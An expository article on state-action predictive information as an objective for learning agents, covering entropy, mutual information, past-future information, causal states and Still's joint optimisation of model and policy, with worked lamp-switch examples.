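# Predictive information as an objective for agents: how much an agent's state and action tell it about its future observations

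## Background: uncertainty, information, and an agent that acts and observes

State-action predictive information measures how much knowing both an agent's current state and its action reduces uncertainty about what it will observe next. An agent is anything that acts on a world and receives observations from it, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program. Susanne Still, in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning* (2009), proposed that an agent maximise this measure both when it builds a model of its world and when it chooses how to act.

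Most artificial agents get their goals from outside. In reinforcement learning, the standard way to train an agent by trial and error, a designer supplies a task reward, a number that goes up when the agent does what the designer wants. An infant kicking in its cot has no such number, and neither does a robot switched on without a job, so it is unclear how either could tell whether it is interacting well with its world. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of measuring the value of experience. It proposes that experience is valuable insofar as it supports a model that can predict the outcomes of actions and guide later behaviour. It sorts existing task-free objectives into three families: curiosity objectives, which reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress; entropy objectives, which reward visits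 to rarely seen situations; and competency objectives, which reward behaviour whose outcomes the agent can reliably tell apart.

Still's measure has something of the last two. An agent scores well when its observations vary a great deal and yet follow predictably from what it knows and does. In symbols,

I(S,A;O) = H(O) − H(O|S,A),

where S is the agent's state, A its action and O its future observations. The score is the uncertainty about the future minus the uncertainty that remains once state and action are known.

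### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The entropy of a variable O is the average uncertainty about it:

H(O) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o),

with the sum running over the possible values o. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none. Ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits, the most that any variable with ten values can have.

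Conditional entropy, H(O|X), is the average uncertainty about O that remains once X is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then lays a second coin beside it with the same face up. The second coin has 1 bit of entropy, but anyone who has seen the first coin has 0 bits of uncertainty about the second. If the person lays the second coin with the wrong face up one time in ten, 0.47 bits remain.

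Mutual information is the difference between the two, I(X;O) = H(O) − H(O|X). It is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about O. The faithful copy shares 1 bit with the original, the careless copy shares 0.53 bits, and two separately tossed coins share 0 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing either the original or the copy reduces uncertainty about the other by the same average amount.

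The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p||q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

A forecaster who gave probability q(x) to the outcome x that occurred has a log-loss of −log₂ q(x) bits, and D(p||q) is the expected extra loss from forecasting with q when p is true. If a coin is fair but the forecaster believes it lands heads nine times in ten, the expected extra loss is 0.74 bits per toss. In the reverse case, where the coin lands heads nine times in ten and the forecaster believes it is fair, the expected extra loss is 0.53 bits, so the order of the two distributions matters.

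Mutual information is itself an average KL divergence. For the objective,

I(S,A;O) = the average, over states and actions, of D( P(o|s,a) || P(o) ).

Suppose one forecaster knows the agent's state and action at each step, and another knows only how often each observation occurs overall. The score is the first forecaster's advantage in bits per step.

### History, internal state, action, observation

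Still describes an agent that works in a loop. The agent has a history h, which always includes the current observation and may also include earlier observations, actions and internal states, as far back as its memory reaches. From this history it derives an internal state s, its summary of the past, and an action a, which may be a whole sequence of movements. The action takes some time and changes the world. The agent then senses the result, and the new observation goes into the next history. The agent tries to predict the stretch of observations that begins once the action is over. Still's symbol for this stretch is z; here it is O, with o for a particular outcome.

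Two probability rules describe such an agent. The policy, P(a|h), gives the probability of each action after each history. The second rule, P(s|h), gives the probability of each internal state, and it may lump many histories together. Both start from the history and neither looks at the other's result, so

P(s,a|h) = P(s|h) P(a|h).

The internal state therefore does not drive the action. It works as an observer inside the agent, summarising the past for the sake of prediction. The prediction itself comes from averaging over all the histories that could lie behind a given state and action:

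P(o|s,a) = (1/P(s,a)) Σ P(o|h,a) P(a|h) P(s|h) P(h), summed over h.

The summary of history and these predictions together make up the agent's world model. In a fully observed world, the current observation contains everything relevant to what comes next, so the agent doesn't need to summarise its history and S can be the state of the world. *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, by Still and Precup, uses this setting, where the score becomes the information that the current state and action carry about the next state.

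"World model" has several meanings in current research, and the differences affect what a score like this one can measure. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model of the environment, which must predict what would follow any sequence of actions, from a model of the agent and environment running together. Both models treat two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions, but the models predict different things, so their states differ. The paper's example is a hidden bit that the agent sees through a noisy sensor. One action resets the bit to a fair coin toss, and the other holds it fixed. An agent that can hold the bit indefinitely can keep gathering evidence about it, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states, one for each degree of belief. A controller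 that repeatedly resets the bit and then holds it once or twice reaches only a few of those beliefs, so a small finite model predicts everything that happens to it.

Still's score averages over the histories and actions that the agent's own policy produces, so knowing what would follow an action the agent never takes does not raise the score. For the same reason, P(o), and therefore the entropy H(O), depends on how the agent behaves.

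### Varied but predictable

A lamp with a push-button switch illustrates the two terms. The agent sees whether the lamp is on (S), presses the button or leaves it alone (A), and looks again (O). The lamp starts on, and the probabilities are long-run frequencies. All figures are in bits.

| Lamp and policy | Uncertainty about O | Left over once S and A are known | Score, I(S,A;O) | Information from S alone |
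|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound switch, never pressed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound switch, pressed on a coin toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound switch, pressed every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty switch (lamp ends in the wrong state one time in ten), pressed on a coin toss | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Loose wire, lamp flickers at random whatever the agent does | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is H(O) minus H(O|S,A). The first term is large when the agent's possible futures are varied, and the second is small when those futures are predictable from what the agent knows and does. An agent that never touches the switch can predict its future perfectly, but it scores zero because there was no uncertainty to remove. With the loose wire, the future is varied but the agent can't predict any of the variation, so the score is again zero. An agent therefore can't raise its score by sitting in a dark corner or staring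 at static.

For a given spread of futures, the score ranges from zero, when the future does not depend on state and action, to H(O), when state and action determine it completely. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* that the score also cannot exceed the entropy of the state-action pair. An agent with two internal states and two actions is therefore limited to 2 bits, however varied its observations are.

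Pressing on a coin toss and pressing every time both earn the full bit, and they earn it differently. When the agent presses at random, the lamp's present state tells nothing about its next one. The action alone tells nothing either, since a press turns the lamp off as often as on. Only the pair settles the matter. When the agent presses every time, the state alone is enough. Hafez and colleagues split the score along this line:

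I(S,A;O) = I(S;O) + I(A;O|S).

The first part is how much the state already tells about the future, and the second is how much the action adds. The second part is close to empowerment, a rival measure. Empowerment is the largest mutual information between actions and later observations that any way of choosing actions could achieve from a given state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) interprets the action's share using the same two terms, as a preference for next states that are varied but predictable given the action. An agent rewarded only for this share would get nothing for pressing every time.

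Hafez and colleagues define learning as an increase in I(S,A;O). The lamp example is a reason to be cautious about this definition, because an agent that already understands the switch completely keeps scoring 1 bit as long as it tosses its coin.

In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) used a task reward to train a simulated robot arm to reach for targets, and measured the score without training on it. As the arm improved over 200,000 steps, its average attempt shrank from about 450 steps to about 5, while the score rose from 3.15 bits to a peak of 3.46 and then fell to 1.93. The entropy of the next state rose from 3.39 to 4.44 bits, so by subtraction the uncertainty left once state and action were known must have grown from about 0.2 bits to 2.5.

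Reid and colleagues interpret the fall in the score as a shift from broad exploration to a small set of effective movements. Part of the fall is probably an artefact of having too little data early on. Their first estimate rests on 5,000 transitions, and the entropies they report for that stage imply that these were spread over the equivalent of about 1,900 equally likely state-action pairs, or fewer than three transitions per pair. A pair that has occurred only once or twice seems to determine what follows, because no other outcome has been observed yet. By the end of training, each pair had hundreds of transitions and this effect had disappeared. As Still warns, estimates of the score tend to be too high when data are limited.

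### Three quantities called "predictive information"

Predictive information grew out of attempts to measure structure in time series. Entropy alone does not do this, because it is highest for pure noise. Physicists wanted a number that would be zero for both perfectly regular and perfectly random series. In the 1980s Peter Grassberger, and James Crutchfield with Karl Young, proposed measures based on the information that a series' past provides about its future. Bialek and Tishby gave the quantity its current name in *Predictive Information* in 1999.

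Two years later, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby gave the full treatment in *Predictability, complexity and learning*. By predictive information they mean the number of bits that a stream's past observations share with its future ones. It equals the entropy of the past plus the entropy of the future minus the entropy of the two together, and they use the way it grows with longer observation as a measure of complexity. They also had a biological reason to study it. Acting takes time, so information about the world is useful only if it helps predict the world when the action takes effect. A basketball player, for example, has to pass to where a teammate will be. But the definition of this quantity, *past-future information*, does not include actions, and the observer does not affect the stream.

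Robot researchers mostly use a shorter version, *sensor-only predictive information*, which is the mutual information I(S;S') between one sensor reading and the next. Here S is a raw reading, not an internal state. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, adopt it because no robot can sample its entire past and future, and they say that it will not come close to the full quantity in most real machines. Their robots estimate it from how often each sensor reading occurs, the policy, and a learned model of the next reading given the present reading and action. The calculation includes the action, but the robot sums over it, so it does not appear in the result. According to *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* (2016), the behaviour that should score well is "diverse but coherent movement". Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in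 *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, test the same quantity as a drive that might support learning any task.

Susanne Still kept the aim of predicting the future, but used the agent's action as well as its internal state to make the prediction. She looked for the simplest model and policy that achieve a given predictive power. The information that state and action together give about future observations, I(S,A;O), is called *state-action predictive information*. Still credits William Bialek with a significant part in the ideas, and her paper with Precup had been circulating as a preprint since the summer of 2006.

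The last column of the lamp table is the sensor-only measure, since the agent sees the lamp directly. This measure is 1 bit for the agent that presses every time and 0 bits for the one that presses on a coin toss, while the state-action measure is the same for both. An experiment with one measure is therefore at best indirect evidence about the other. Still and Precup found the same kind of disagreement in a small world where maximizing each measure leads to a different policy.

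*VJEPA* (2026) also uses the term "predictive information", for the information that a neural network's internal description of the present carries about its description of the future. This is closer to past-future information than to Still's measure. Predicted information gain has a similar name but is the expected reduction in an agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis about the world is true. *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* warns against confusing it with predictive information. According to that paper, maximising predictive information between successive sensor readings leads to inputs that change often and stay predictable, but does not by itself make learning fast.

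## Theory of a learner that only watches

Still's objective builds on the theory of past-future information, in which the observer only watches. Write H(N) for the entropy of N successive observations. If the statistics of the stream do not drift over time, the information that N past observations carry about the next M is

I = H(N) + H(M) − H(N+M).

A constant stream has no entropy, so its past-future information is 0 bits. A stream of fair coin flips has plenty of entropy, but the flips are independent, so N past flips and M future flips share N + M − (N+M) = 0 bits. The lamp that someone presses at every step produces a strictly alternating stream, 010101…. For an observer who doesn't know whether the stream began with 0 or 1, the first symbol carries 1 bit and determines all the later ones. A stretch of any length therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, and the past-future information is 1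 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Crutchfield and Feldman prove in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* that a stream repeating with period p has log₂ p bits of past-future information, which is the information an observer needs to find its place in the cycle.

### Entropy that grows more slowly than the stream

For a noisy stream, H(N) grows almost in proportion to N. It helps to split it into two parts,

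H(N) = hN + E(N),

where h is the entropy rate, the uncertainty per observation that remains however much of the past the observer has seen, and E(N) is the remainder, which grows more slowly than N. In the formula for past-future information the linear parts cancel, since hN + hM − h(N+M) = 0. This leaves E(N) + E(M) − E(N+M). When the future is very long, lengthening it by N observations barely changes E, so the last two terms cancel as well. The information that N observations give about the entire future is therefore E(N).

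Grassberger studied this remainder in 1986 under the name "effective measure complexity". According to *Thinking about the brain*, he argued from examples rather than axioms that it matches the intuitive idea of complexity. Crutchfield and his co-workers call it excess entropy, and Crutchfield and Feldman prove that the sublinear part of the entropy equals the mutual information between an infinite past and an infinite future when it is finite. But this quantity is often infinite. Grassberger had already found that it grows without limit at the onset of chaos, and Bialek and colleagues mainly studied how it grows.

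E(N) grows more slowly than N, so in any stream with some lasting randomness, the share of the observed entropy that helps with prediction shrinks towards zero as N grows.

The link to learning comes from looking at one prediction at a time. Suppose an ideal learner predicts each observation from the N before it, using the correct conditional probabilities. Its average log-loss is H(N+1) − H(N). With an unlimited past the loss would be h. The difference is

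Λ(N) = E(N+1) − E(N).

So the rate at which past-future information grows is the ideal learner's excess prediction error, and a plot of Λ(N) is a learning curve. Summing this excess error from the first observation to the Nth gives E(N). A stream with more past-future information therefore has more to learn, and its ideal learner accumulates more excess error while learning it.

### Three kinds of growth

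Bialek and colleagues introduce the growth classes with a simulation. They generated three chains of a billion spins, each spin a tiny magnet pointing up or down, and treated each chain as a stream of binary digits. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. In the second, that strength was redrawn at random every 400,000 spins. The third used the same schedule, but distant spins also influenced each other, more weakly with distance, and all the strengths were redrawn. H(N) looks like a straight line for all three chains. Subtracting the linear part leaves E(N), which is flat for the fixed chain, grows logarithmically for the chain with one changing strength, and grows as a power of N for the chain with many.

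E(N) stays bounded when there is only a fixed amount to find out, such as the phase of a cycle, or when the best prediction depends only on the recent past, as in a Markov chain, where only the latest observation matters. The excess error then falls faster than 1/N. E(N) grows logarithmically when an unknown rule with a fixed number of parameters governs the stream, and the excess error then falls as 1/N. It grows as a power law, E(N) ∝ Nᵃ with a between 0 and 1, when more data keep revealing finer detail. The excess error then falls more slowly, as Nᵃ⁻¹.

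For a rule with K parameters, the result is

E(N) ≈ (K/2) log₂ N bits.

After N observations, the data are typically about 2^(−N·D) times as probable under a wrong parameter value as under the true one, where D is the KL divergence per observation between the true distribution and the wrong one. Values with D much above 1/N are therefore effectively ruled out. Close to the true value, D grows as the square of the distance, so the remaining values lie within about 1/√N of it in each of the K parameter directions. They occupy a fraction of roughly N^(−K/2) of the original range, and narrowing the range that far takes (K/2) log₂ N bits.

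A coin of unknown bias is the simplest case, with K = 1. Suppose that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The average entropy rate is then 0.721 bits per toss, and after k heads in N tosses the ideal forecast for heads is (k+1)/(N+2). The entropies have an exact formula, which gives these values in bits:

| Tosses seen, N | Entropy of those tosses, H(N) | Past-future information, E(N) | Excess loss on the next toss | Approximation, 1/(2N ln 2) |
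|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.45 | 1.23 | 0.0556 | 0.0721 |
| 100 | 74.88 | 2.74 | 0.0070 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000 | 725.73 | 4.38 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

Each tenfold increase in data should add ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits. The actual increases are 1.51 and 1.64 bits, so the formula describes the growth well from about a hundred tosses on, although its total is too high by a constant of about 0.6 bits. After a thousand tosses, only 4.38 bits, or 0.6% of the entropy the learner has taken in, bear on the future. This is exactly the amount of information the tosses give about the coin's bias, because only the bias connects past tosses with future ones.

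### When the learning curve is right

The formula with K depends heavily on its assumptions. The K parameters are drawn once from a prior distribution and then stay fixed. The learner knows the prior and the family of possible rules, and averages over all the rules in proportion to how well they fit. The true rule is therefore always in the learner's family. Similar parameter values must give similar predictions, and no parameter can be redundant. Finally, once the parameters are known, the stream must have no long-range correlations that add growing terms to E(N).

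If the true rule lies outside the family, the curve can be badly wrong. For example, a learner certain that the alternating stream is independent coin tosses will settle on a bias of one half and lose 1 bit on every symbol forever, although the stream is perfectly predictable after its first symbol. E(N) is a property of the stream, and it describes a learner's learning curve only if the learner can find the stream's regularities.

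Counting parameters can mislead even inside the family. Bialek and colleagues give the example of a variable between 0 and 2π with a probability density proportional to exp(−sin αx). The only parameter is α, but a large enough α produces so many narrow peaks that they can fit almost any small data set. If the prior allows very large values of α, the learner keeps preferring a wrong density with many peaks until there are enough data to outweigh the whole range of allowed values. The expected ½ log₂ N appears only after that, perhaps never in practice. They suggest that learning in such problems may involve sudden "aha!" moments instead of a smooth learning curve.

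If long-range correlations within the stream also make E(N) grow logarithmically, their coefficient adds to K, and no amount of data can separate the two contributions. Sometimes the same stream can be described equally well by a hidden constant that the observer gradually learns or by distant observations that influence each other directly. Growth in E(N) is therefore good evidence that the distant past helps with prediction, but weak evidence about why it helps.

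### Streams with no fixed number of parameters

Bialek and colleagues illustrate power-law growth with a learner that estimates a smooth probability distribution without assuming a formula for it. With N samples, the learner can in effect divide the range into about √N bins and estimate the distribution's height in each. The number of parameters grows with the data, and E(N) grows as √N.

They suspect that much biological learning looks like this. They estimate that 10 square millimetres of the brain area for recognising objects contain about 5 billion synapses, while ten years of waking eye movements supply at most a billion glimpses. A formula for N much larger than K is of little use when there are more parameters than examples. The argument is rough, since a synapse need not be an independent parameter, but it shows how far an animal may be from the logarithmic regime.

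Language is the case with the most data. In 1951, Claude Shannon had readers guess the next letter of a text, and he thought that the remaining uncertainty levelled off after about 100 letters of context. Hilberg reanalysed the results in 1990 and found that the uncertainty kept falling slowly, roughly as 1/√N, which would put E(N) in the power-law class. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the guessing game with four language models in place of the readers. On web text, the average number of bits the models needed for the next character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, while on poems it seemed to reach a plateau.

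That is strong evidence for very long-range structure in English prose, and correlations between characters, counted directly without a language model, support it. The growth class is less certain because the decline is much slower than the earlier, shorter data suggested. A model's loss is also only an upper limit on the true uncertainty, so part of the decline could come from models capturing regularities they had missed. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) proposes that the decline remaining at long contexts comes mostly from learning, as uncertainty about the grammar that produced the text shrinks.

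### Which parts of the past to keep

Past-future information is an amount. It leaves open which features of the past carry it, and a learner with limited memory needs to know.

A learner can group histories into causal states, where two histories share a state if they give exactly the same probabilities for the future. The causal state retains all the past-future information, and no other summary that does so has a lower entropy. Crutchfield and Young called this entropy the statistical complexity in 1989. It can be much larger than the past-future information itself. For example, consider a stream of 0s and 1s in which each symbol is a fair coin flip, except that a 0 is always followed by a 1. Only the last symbol affects the probabilities of what comes next, and it is a 0 a third of the time. There are therefore two causal states with an entropy of 0.92 bits, but the past-future information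 is only 0.25 bits. The learner has to store 0.92 bits to capture those 0.25 bits because the symbol after a 1 is still a coin flip, and its outcome reveals little about which state came before it.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed another answer, the information bottleneck: compress one variable while keeping what it says about another. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, pointed out the connection with causal states, and Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, worked it out for time series. The learner chooses a summary R of the past to maximise

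I(R; future) − λ I(past; R).

The number λ is the price of memory, in bits of prediction per bit stored. The best summary assigns a past to a state r with probability proportional to

P(r) exp(−D/λ),

where D is the KL divergence from the future that this past implies to the future that r predicts. At a high price, all pasts blur into one state that predicts nothing. As the price falls, the states separate and the predictions sharpen.

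As λ approaches zero, this procedure recovers the causal states. The exponential becomes so steep that each past is assigned with certainty to the state with the closest prediction. If the number of states is unlimited, the closest prediction can be an exact match, so no predictive information is lost. Many groupings achieve this, including a verbatim record of the whole past. The causal states are the smallest of these groupings, and the smallest scores best for any λ above zero. At exactly zero, the verbatim record ties with the causal states, so maximising prediction alone is not enough to find them, as Still and colleagues note.

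Before that limit, how much predictive information a learner loses by using less memory depends on the stream. In the cycle 0011 0011…, the phase carries 2 bits of predictive information and a one-bit memory captures exactly one of them, so the learner loses as much predictive information as it saves in memory. Still and colleagues also tried a stream in which two random bits precede a third that indicates whether they differ. Cutting the summary from eight states to four reduced the memory by two thirds but lost only half of the predictive information. These calculations used known probabilities. In short records, chance patterns look like extra states, so Still and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the number of states. With this correction, their method correctly found two states from 100 symbols of the stream in which a 1 always follows a 0.

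### Is this the natural measure of complexity?

Bialek and colleagues argue that the unbounded part of past-future information is the only measure of a stream's complexity that meets certain simple requirements. They start from the conditions that Shannon used to single out entropy: the measure should rise with the number of equally likely signals, add up over independent parts, and average properly over a tree of successive choices. Only entropy satisfies these conditions, so they add two more to separate complexity from noise. The measure must not depend on the coordinates used to record a continuous signal, which rules out the part of the entropy proportional to N. It must also be unaffected by changes that involve only neighbouring observations, such as spelling mistakes that a reader can correct from nearby letters. This rules out any constant part of E(N) and leaves only the part that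 grows without limit.

Nemenman (2000), in *Information Theory and Learning*, describes the uniqueness result as a proof. The joint paper calls it an argument, which seems right. Shannon's theorem is proven, as are the minimality of causal states and, wherever the limits exist, the equality between past-future information and the sublinear part of the entropy. But the requirements behind the uniqueness result are choices. So is the decision to measure an average over all the streams a source might produce, whereas Kolmogorov's measure of complexity applies to a single string.

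The requirement about neighbouring observations gives the constant stream, the alternating stream and a cycle a million steps long the same complexity, since none of them has an unbounded part. Anyone who thinks a long cycle is more complex than a short one will want to keep the constant terms and drop the requirement.

Even with the constants included, past-future information misses a lot of a stream's structure. Crutchfield and Feldman compare a stream that repeats 11000 with one that repeats 10000. Both have log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of past-future information, but an observer needs 2.4 symbols on average to find its place in the first and 2.8 in the second. Statistical complexity measures the memory that prediction requires, so it ranks streams differently again. Past-future information is a natural measure of how much can be learned about the future from the past, but it is not the only measure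 of complexity.

### Watching without choosing

The theory so far assumes that the learner does not affect the data stream. As Still observes, most learning theory makes the same assumption, although animals and experimenters change what they observe by acting. When a learner's actions affect what it observes, the probabilities that determine H(N) depend on its policy, and so do the growth class, the learning curve and the causal states.

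Someone who watches the lamp while another person presses the switch at every step sees it strictly alternate between on and off. After one observation, the watcher knows the phase of the alternation and has no excess error left to remove. The learning is complete by every measure in the theory, but the watcher has never seen what happens when nobody presses the switch and cannot find out without being able to act.

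## Adding actions: the objective and the behaviour it implies

Once the watcher can reach the switch, there are two things to decide: what to remember about the lamp and when to press. The agent's actions determine what there is to predict, and its memory is useful only if it helps predict where those actions lead. Still therefore treats the two decisions as one problem. Over all summaries of history, P(s|h), and all policies, P(a|h), the agent maximises

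I(S,A;O) − λ I(S;h) − μ I(A;h).

The first term rewards predictive information, and the other two penalize memory. The weights λ and μ set the size of these penalties, in bits of prediction per bit of memory. Without actions, the problem reduces to the information bottleneck for time series.

### The two memory costs

I(S;h) measures the memory required by the model, as the number of bits that the internal state retains about the history. I(A;h) measures the memory required by the policy, or how much the agent's choice of action depends on the history. I(A;h) is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and for one that chooses by tossing a coin, because their actions reveal nothing about the past.

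Suppose the lamp has either the push-button from before, which reverses its state, or a rocker switch with an "on" side and an "off" side. The agent can remember the lamp's current state and predicts only its next state. All figures are in bits.

| Switch and policy | Score | Model memory needed | Policy memory | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-button, pressed every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − λ |
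| Push-button, pressed on a coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − λ |
| Rocker, always the side that changes the lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − μ |
| Rocker, side chosen on a coin toss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A press of the push-button can turn the lamp on or off, so the agent has to remember whether it was on. With the rocker, the action alone determines the result, so an agent that presses a random side gets the full bit without looking at the lamp first, while one that always changes the lamp has to look. If λ is above 1, the push-button agent does best to remember nothing and predict nothing.

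Still's objective keeps the two penalties separate because an agent may be short of one kind of memory and not the other. For example, robots that send each other their internal states over a narrow channel need compact states, but each robot can still have an elaborate policy. The information that the state holds about the history can also overlap with the information that the action holds. The sum of the two amounts is then larger, by I(S;A), than the information that state and action hold together, so the objective penalizes the shared information twice.

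There is also a physical reason to penalise memory. *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations* (Still, 2017) analyses an engine that records data about a system and uses the record to extract work. Storing the record produces heat of at least kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The engine can recover energy only from bits that predict something relevant to what it does later, so storing other bits wastes energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so this theoretical limit is of little use for estimating how much energy a real robot uses.

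Mutual information is also an imperfect measure of what a device must store or transmit. Marzen (2024), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, points out that the length of a code for the agent's actions is closer to their entropy, H(A), which is almost always larger than the mutual information. For the coin-tossing agent, the mutual information is zero, but transmitting its actions would take one bit each.

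### The best policy for a given model

To find the best policy, Still asks how the objective changes when the agent becomes slightly more likely to take action a after history h. Leaving out a common factor P(h) and constants that do not depend on the action, the score changes by

G(a,h) = the average, over s and o, of log [P(o|s,a)/P(o)],

where s comes from the agent's summary of h, and o from the true probabilities P(o|h,a). The cost of the policy changes by μ log [P(a|h)/P(a)], where P(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall. At the optimum, the agent cannot gain by moving probability from one action to another, so G minus this cost must be the same for every action it uses after h. Solving for the policy gives

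P(a|h) = P(a) exp[G(a,h)/μ] / Z(h),

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (If G is in bits, the exponential has base 2.)

If the agent takes action a after history h, a forecaster who knows its state and action has an expected advantage of G(a,h) over one who knows only how often each observation occurs overall. The average of G(a,h) over all histories and actions is the score, so the agent tends to take the actions with the largest expected advantage.

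The parameter μ determines how strong this tendency is. Suppose an agent uses two actions equally often overall, but after a certain history G is 1 bit higher for one of them. At μ = 1 the agent takes that action twice as often as the other, and at μ = 0.1 it takes it 1,024 times as often. When μ is very high, the agent ignores its history and takes each action at its overall frequency.

### Exploration and control

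Still splits G into two divergences:

G(a,h) = D(P(o|h,a) || P(o)) − the average over s of D(P(o|h,a) || P(o|s,a)).

The first divergence, the exploration term, is large for actions whose results differ from the average future. If the lamp is on nine times in ten, the term is 3.32 bits for an action certain to leave it off, but only 0.15 bits for one certain to leave it on. An action that makes the lamp flicker at random has 0.74 bits, so a noisy action can score higher than a predictable one whose result is very common. But if the lamp is on half the time, the term is 1 bit for either certain result and zero for the random flicker.

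The divergence that Still subtracts, the control term, measures how far the true future after an action departs from what the agent's internal state predicts. Subtracting it favours actions whose results match the prediction. Consider an agent with only one internal state, and so no memory, and a lamp that has both a push-button and a rocker. The lamp is on half the time, and the agent uses the button equally often whether it is on or off. The button always has a definite result, but the agent can't predict which, so the control term is 1 bit and G is zero. The rocker's result is the same whether the lamp was on or off, so the control term is zero and G is 1 bit, which makes the rocker the better choice.

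"Control" here means making the world behave as predicted, not bringing about any particular result. When the internal state captures everything in the history that matters, the control term is zero for every action the agent takes, and only the exploration term remains. Noise still lowers G, because the exploration term equals the expected loss of a forecaster who knows only the overall frequencies, minus the remaining uncertainty about the action's result.

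### Exploration without randomness

In reinforcement learning, agents often explore by acting partly at random. In Boltzmann exploration, a common method, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the total reward it expects after the action and T is a "temperature". As T approaches zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it stops exploring.

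Still's policy has the same exponential form, with μ as the temperature. As μ approaches zero, the policy again becomes deterministic if no actions tie, and the agent always takes the action with the highest G. But G includes the exploration term, so the agent still prefers unusual results even when its policy is no longer random.

Ties are not rare, however. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press the push-button, pressing and waiting both have a G of 1 bit whether the lamp is on or off, so lowering μ does not change the agent's policy.

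The exploration term also depends on the policy. An agent that keeps producing an unusual result makes it common, which lowers the term for that result and raises it for the others. This pushes the agent towards varied observations, but it does not make the agent try every action in each place. In a deterministic world with n possible observations, no policy can score more than log₂ n bits, and an agent that cycles through all n observations reaches that maximum while trying only one action in each place. Marzen notes that maximising the score with weak penalties usually leads to such large periodic loops. Still and Precup write that the penalty on policy memory prevents undesirable repetition. The penalty discourages loops that need different actions in different places, but it is zero for an agent that presses the push-button every time, even though that agent repeats itself forever.

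### The best model for a given policy

The best summary of history has the form

P(s|h) = P(s) exp[−E(s,h)/λ] / Z(h),

where E(s,h) is the average, over the actions that the agent takes after h, of D(P(o|h,a) || P(o|s,a)). This is the bottleneck solution, except that the mismatch between the true future and the predicted one is now an average over the agent's own actions. The price λ works as it does for a passive observer, except that an agent with only one state can still predict from its action.

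As λ approaches zero, an agent with enough states loses no predictive information. Both I(h,A;O) and I(S,A;O) measure a forecaster's advantage over someone who knows only P(o). One forecaster knows the full history and the other knows only the internal state, so the difference between the two quantities is the loss from using the state in place of the history:

I(h,A;O) − I(S,A;O) = the average of D(P(o|h,a) || P(o|s,a)).

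This loss is never negative. If the agent lumps histories together only when they lead to the same predictions for each action it takes, the loss is zero and I(S,A;O) = I(h,A;O), the most that any summary can achieve. One state per history is always enough, and usually far fewer will do. With such a model, the best policy makes I(h,A;O), the information available for the model to capture, as large as possible given the penalty for doing so.

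These states are a version of the causal states from the theory of passive observers, but they depend on the policy. For an agent that takes a definite action A(h) after each history, Still counts two histories h and h′ as equivalent if

P(o|h,A(h)) = P(o|h′,A(h′)).

If the agent presses the push-button every time, "lamp on" and "lamp off" lead to different futures, so they are different states. If it presses only when the lamp is off, the lamp is always on afterwards, so one state is enough.

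This grouping, which Still describes as similar to causal states, isn't always the smallest one that predicts perfectly. The agent that always uses the rocker to change the lamp has two different futures, so Still's rule gives it two states. But which future is coming can already be predicted from its action, so one internal state would be enough.

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) defines causal states that do not depend on a policy. Two histories share a state only if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every sequence of future inputs. By this definition, the push-button lamp has two states however the agent behaves. Barnett and Crutchfield call Still's proposal promising but say it lacks a systematic approach to structure. They suggest describing agent and world as two machines, each taking the other's output as its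 input.

Their definition can require a much larger model, as with the hidden bit that needs infinitely many states. Still's definition needs fewer states in such cases, but they are guaranteed to be sufficient only while the agent keeps its policy. For example, the agent that presses only when the lamp is off doesn't need to remember the lamp's state to make predictions. If it starts pressing at random, it will need that information, which its states no longer record.

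### Computing the solution

The formulas for the policy and the model each contain quantities that depend on the other, so Still solves them by iteration:

1. Start with a guess for P(s|h) and P(a|h).
2. From these, calculate the overall frequencies P(s), P(a) and P(o), and the prediction P(o|s,a) for each pair of state and action.
3. Use the two exponential formulas to calculate a new model and a new policy.
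4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The result depends on the initial guess, so an agent can get stuck in a solution that is not the best one. An action whose overall frequency P(a) starts at zero stays at zero, because the policy formula multiplies by P(a). If all internal states start with identical predictions, no history fits one state better than another, and their predictions stay identical.

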